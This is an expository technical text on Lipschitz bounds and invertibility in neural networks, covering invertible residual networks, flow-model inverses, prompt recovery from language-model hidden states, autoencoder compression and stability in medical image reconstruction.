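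Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness gives one reason to expect pruned networks to have larger Lipschitz constants. Removing 90% of the weights raises the law's lower bound on the constant by a factor of about 3.2, ignoring logarithmic factors. A network whose constant is far above that bound can lose weights without its constant increasing.

Compression can also lower the Lipschitz bound when it is designed to. Gupta and Verma's method for converting pretrained vision transformers resembles pruning, since it moves the weights towards zero while keeping each layer's output close to the original. It lowered the models' calculated bounds by many orders of magnitude but reduced their accuracy.

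## When can an input be reconstructed from a network's features?

A Lipschitz bound alone does not make a network's input recoverable. If the features contain small errors, recovery also needs a limit on how much the network shrinks distances. A bi-Lipschitz map f has both limits, so there are numbers m > 0 and K with

m · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

The lower bound m makes the inverse map Lipschitz, with constant at most 1/m. Suppose the features of x are measured with an error of at most δ, and we pick any input whose features are within δ of the measured values. The features of the two inputs differ by at most 2δ, so the inputs differ by at most 2δ/m.

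The function that keeps x₁ and multiplies x₂ by 0.001 has Lipschitz constant 1 and maps different inputs to different outputs. But its lower Lipschitz constant m is 0.001, so an error of 0.01 in the second output changes the recovered x₂ by 10.

Any continuous function that maps every possible array of 3,072 pixel values to ten class scores gives some different arrays the same scores, so the scores alone cannot always identify the input. Reconstruction therefore requires a larger set of features or a restricted set of inputs.

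### Invertible residual blocks

A residual block computes y = x + g(x). If the added branch g has a Lipschitz constant c below 1, it can't cancel the difference between two inputs:

‖y − y′‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − c) · ‖x − x′‖.

The inverse therefore has Lipschitz constant at most 1/(1 − c). The block x − 0.9 · max(0, x) reaches this bound. It returns 0.1x for positive x, so its inverse stretches distances there by a factor of 10, which equals 1/(1 − 0.9).

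The iteration that finds x replaces each guess with y − g(guess), which multiplies the distance to x by at most c. It takes 66 steps to guarantee a thousandfold reduction in this distance when c = 0.9, and 10 steps when c = 0.5.

Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018), in *Invertible Residual Networks*, built image classifiers from such blocks. They limited the spectral norm of every convolution to c and replaced the layers that shrink the image with invertible ones. The table gives the error rates on test images, in percent:

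| Limit c on each convolution | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.38 | 6.69 | 23.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 6.78 | 24.58 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 6.93 | 25.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 8.71 | 29.45 |

Making the network invertible reduced accuracy only slightly at c = 0.9 and clearly more at c = 0.5. Reconstruction errors became too small to see after 5 to 20 steps, far fewer than the 66 needed to guarantee a thousandfold reduction with a Lipschitz constant of 0.9. One reason is that each branch contains three convolutions, so its constant is at most 0.9³, or about 0.73, and 22 steps are enough for the same guarantee.

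The provable stability of the whole network is much weaker. With a branch constant of 0.73, the inverse of each block has a Lipschitz bound of about 3.7, and the bounds for the 54 blocks of the CIFAR networks multiply to about 10³⁰. Rounding errors amplified by 10³⁰ would destroy any image, yet the reconstructions were nearly perfect. Like forward product bounds, this bound allows for every block reaching its worst case at once.

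The same design without the limit on c did not reconstruct CIFAR images, even after 100 steps per block, but it did reconstruct MNIST digits. A branch constant below 1 is therefore sufficient for reconstruction but not necessary. The iteration can also fail when an inverse exists. The block x + 2x = 3x is easy to invert, but if each new guess is y − 2 · (previous guess), the guesses move further from the answer at every step. Behrmann and colleagues examined the singular values of the CIFAR networks, which also suggested that these networks were not invertible.

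### Invertible attention

The same method can't guarantee an inverse for a residual block with dot-product attention on unbounded inputs, because attention then has no finite Lipschitz constant and no fixed rescaling can bring it below 1. Kim and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice on attention layers with 8 heads and random weights. They gave the layers 64 tokens with 64 entries each and computed x + c · attention(x) for c = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. One token was zero and the others were random, an arrangement in which dot-product attention can be very sensitive to small changes in its input. They ran the iteration and recorded the largest reconstruction error in a batch of 128 inputs.

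The iteration recovered the inputs with distance attention if c was small enough. It failed with dot-product attention, and also with weights from a trained model. In this test, c multiplies the output of attention and is not its Lipschitz constant, so the iteration was not guaranteed to recover the inputs at c = 0.9, even with distance attention.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a block can be invertible even if its branch's Lipschitz constant is not below 1, but they still conclude from the test that the dot-product version is not invertible in practice. The test shows only that this iteration fails at the tested inputs.

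Dividing distance attention by its Lipschitz bound guarantees that the attention block has an inverse. But if LayerNorm follows the residual sum, as in a post-norm transformer, it must be removed because it is not invertible. It subtracts the mean, so adding the same number to every entry of a vector leaves its output unchanged. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing it with an invertible normalization.

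### Inverses that fail on a computer

Some networks have an exact inverse formula but no stable inverse. An affine coupling block splits its input into two parts and leaves the first unchanged. It multiplies the second by a scale and adds a shift, both computed from the first. The inverse recomputes the scale and shift from the unchanged part, subtracts the shift and divides by the scale.

Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, give an example in which every block multiplies a number by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. An input of 1 settles near 0.137. After eight blocks the input contributes only 10⁻⁸ to the result, while neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers of this size are about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ apart. Rounding therefore erases the input, although the formula for the inverse is still correct.

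Affine blocks and their inverses have Lipschitz bounds only on bounded regions. Additive blocks, which shift but don't scale, have bounds on the whole space if the shift is a Lipschitz function.

They then tested two image generators trained on CIFAR-10. Glow uses affine blocks, and Residual Flow uses invertible residual blocks. The table shows how well each model recovered images from its own features:

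| Images | Glow: share with infinite error | Glow: average error on the rest | Residual Flow: average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.00006 | 0.029 |
| House numbers | 0% | 0.00006 | 0.073 |
| Textures | 37% | 0.078 | 0.020 |
| Gaussian noise | 100% | – | 0.007 |

Residual Flow never produced an infinite reconstruction error, but on CIFAR-10 its error was about 460 times Glow's. Glow's training objective rewards large singular values of the Jacobian, which keeps the inverse stable, but only at the training images. A guarantee for all inputs requires limits on the blocks themselves. Local stability may be enough if the model will only be used on images similar to those it was trained on.

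### Language models and their prompts

A transformer with LayerNorm can't be injective on arbitrary vectors, meaning that some different inputs must have the same output. Real prompts, however, are sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that a language model almost surely gives different prompts different hidden vectors at the last token. They assume random initial weights, a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, and smooth components such as GELU and a LayerNorm with epsilon above zero. The proof has four steps:

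1. For two given prompts, the squared distance between their last hidden vectors is a real-analytic function of the weights, which means that a power series describes it near every point.
2. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of volume zero, as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area.
3. Some choice of weights separates the two prompts, for example by making the last token attend to the first position where they differ. The function is therefore not zero everywhere.
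4. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights that confuse any pair still have volume zero. Random initialization misses them with probability one, and gradient descent can't squeeze a region of positive volume into them.

The theorem is about exact real numbers. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and accepts prompts of up to 1,024 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ prompts. The last hidden vector of GPT-2 Small can take at most 10³⁶⁹⁹ values when stored as 768 16-bit numbers, so some prompts must share a vector. Such a pair may never come up in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts from web text, books and code in several models and found no two vectors closer than their threshold of 10⁻⁶.

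### Recovering a prompt with SIPIT

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from the hidden vectors at one layer. It needs the vector at every position, not just the last. In these models the vector at position t depends only on tokens 1 to t, so SIPIT can work from left to right:

1. Try candidates for the first token, compute the hidden vector for each, and stop when one matches the observed vector.
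2. Keep that token and try candidates for the second, and so on to the end.

SIPIT recovers a prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of V in at most T · V trials, using gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 GPT-2 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token in an average of 28 seconds, while trying candidates in random order took over an hour.

The theorem implies that the last vector alone contains enough information to recover the input, but doing so efficiently remains an open problem. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) use gradients to search for embeddings that reproduce GPT-2's last-layer vectors, and choose a token only at the end of each search. Their method recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% when it considered more candidate tokens.

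These results matter for privacy because a service that stores or transmits hidden vectors may be handling its users' text. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that such vectors need the same legal protection as the prompts.

### Why injective does not mean stable

Injectivity guarantees only that different prompts have different vectors. The distance between two of these vectors could be 10⁻⁹, and a slightly larger error could then make one prompt look like the other.

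Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT recovers the input if every error in the observed vectors is smaller than Δ/2, where Δ is the smallest distance between the vectors of two candidate tokens after the same earlier text. With a larger error, the observed vector may be closer to the wrong candidate. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance they found between any two sampled prompts was 0.001. If Δ were that small, the guarantee would cover only errors below 0.0005.

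The smallest distance rose to 0.129 in the middle layer and 0.620 in the last. Hidden vectors tend to get longer with depth, and rounding errors grow with them, so the last layer isn't 620 times as tolerant of noise. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found that the distances in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models stayed roughly constant across layers after correction for the typical length of the vectors.

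He also estimated the lower Lipschitz constant m, the distance between two prompts' last vectors divided by the number of positions where the prompts differ. The estimates fell as the text got longer. This agrees with the bound by Qiao and colleagues, which implies that replacing one early token in a very long text hardly changes a transformer's output. The last vectors of two such texts can differ but be too close to tell apart. SIPIT avoids this problem because it compares texts that differ in their last token, which the bound does not cover.

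Sampling makes m look too large, because the closest pair of prompts may be missing from the sample.

The two groups' results on quantization differ but are compatible. With 4-bit weights, Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions, and SIPIT still recovered all 50 short prompts in each of two models. With 4-bit activations, von Strauss found some different prompts with identical vectors, mostly in deeper layers. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different model, which can still separate prompts, while rounding the activations can merge nearby vectors directly.

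### Dropping parts of an autoencoder's code

In an autoencoder, an encoder network turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, called a code, and a decoder network learns to reconstruct the image from the code. A Lipschitz bound on the decoder limits how much the reconstruction can worsen when the code is shortened further.

Suppose the decoder is K-Lipschitz and the i-th number in the code has standard deviation σᵢ over the dataset. Chen and Fuge (2024), in *Compressing Latent Space via Least Volume*, prove that fixing some of these numbers at their means raises the average reconstruction error by at most

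K · √(sum of σᵢ² over the fixed numbers).

Fixing them moves each code by some distance, and the decoder stretches that distance by at most a factor of K. The square root in the formula is the root mean square of these distances, which is at least as large as their average.

If ten numbers in the code each have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the decoder's Lipschitz constant K is 1, fixing those numbers at their means adds at most 0.032 to the error. When K is 1,000, the bound is about 32, which is too large to be useful. Without a limit on K, an encoder could shrink its codes a thousandfold and the decoder could enlarge them again, so a small standard deviation would not mean that a number is unimportant.

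Chen and Fuge train an autoencoder to make the product of the standard deviations of its code entries small, while spectral normalization keeps the decoder's Lipschitz constant at 1 or below. On image datasets, this reduced the number of code entries the decoder needed. Without the limit on the decoder, the standard deviations fell by orders of magnitude, but the method did not effectively reduce the number of entries needed.

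A decoder with Lipschitz constant K also keeps the codes of distant images apart. If two images are a distance D apart and the autoencoder reconstructs both to within δ, the reconstructions are at least D − 2δ apart, so the codes are at least (D − 2δ)/K apart.

### Accuracy and stability in image reconstruction

In medical imaging, the features are physical measurements, and the scanner can't be trained to keep the measurements of different images apart. To save time, a scanner may take fewer measurements than the image has pixels, so quite different images can have nearly the same measurements. A neural network trained on past scans fills in the missing information.

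Suppose two images a distance D apart give measurements only η apart, and the network recovers both to within δ. By the triangle inequality, the Lipschitz constant of the reconstruction map is at least

(D − 2δ) / η.

Suppose two images are D = 10 apart, their features are η = 0.01 apart, and a reconstruction map recovers each image to within δ = 1. The map's Lipschitz constant must then be at least (10 − 2 × 1)/0.01 = 800, and an error of 0.01 in the features can change the reconstruction from something close to one image into something close to the other. This bound applies to every reconstruction method. A map with a constant of 10 would be wrong by at least (10 − 10 × 0.01)/2 = 4.95 on one of the two images.

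The conflict disappears if one of the images never occurs, because the method then need not recover it. A network can learn from training data which images occur, but it may also learn to ignore a rare detail that is really there. The bound describes the worst error in the measurements, so random noise may do much less harm.

This trade-off is explicit in invertible residual networks, which *Invertible Residual Networks* suggested using for such problems. If the residual branch has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, the inverse amplifies differences by at most 1/(1 − L). With L = 0.9, a detail that the scanner records at a thousandth of its true size is restored to at most a hundredth. L = 0.999 would allow full recovery, but the iteration that computes the inverse could need about 6,900 steps to reduce the error a thousandfold. In the experiments of *How Regularization Terms Make Invertible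 Neural Networks Bayesian Point Estimators* (2025), 10 to 20 steps were enough in most cases, depending on L.

*Bayesian view on the training of invertible residual networks* (2023) shows that the inverse of an invertible residual network is a rescaled network of the same kind. In one dimension, if the network's slope lies between 1 − L and 1 + L, the slope of its inverse lies between 1/(1 + L) and 1/(1 − L). Multiplying the inverse by 1 − L² brings its slope back to the original range.

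### Denoisers inside an iterative method

Another approach uses a denoiser, a network trained to remove noise from images, inside an iterative method. If A is the matrix that turns an image into measurements y, each step moves the current image x towards agreement with the measurements and then cleans it up:

x ← denoise(x − τAᵀ(Ax − y)).

If τ is at most 2/‖A‖², the part inside the brackets never increases the distance between two images. A denoiser with Lipschitz constant c below 1 then makes the whole step shrink distances, so the iteration converges to a single image from any starting point. Comparing the results for two sets of measurements shows that the reconstruction map has constant at most

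c · τ · ‖A‖ / (1 − c).

With τ = ‖A‖ = 1 and c = 0.9, this is 9. The method is stable, so by the earlier argument it must be wrong by about 5 on at least one of the two images that are 10 apart.

A Lipschitz constant below 1 also conflicts with the denoiser's task, because a perfect denoiser would leave clean images unchanged and so preserve the distance between any two of them, which requires a constant of at least 1. With a constant of exactly 1, the iteration may circle without converging, as repeated 90-degree rotations do. Averaging the denoiser's output with its input prevents this if the iteration has a fixed point and τ is below 2/‖A‖².

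Even when the iteration converges, the reconstruction can be unstable. For example, a denoiser that returns its input unchanged has Lipschitz constant 1, and the iteration then converges to an image that fits the measurements as closely as possible. If the scanner records some detail at a thousandth of its true strength, any error in that measurement is a thousand times larger in the image.
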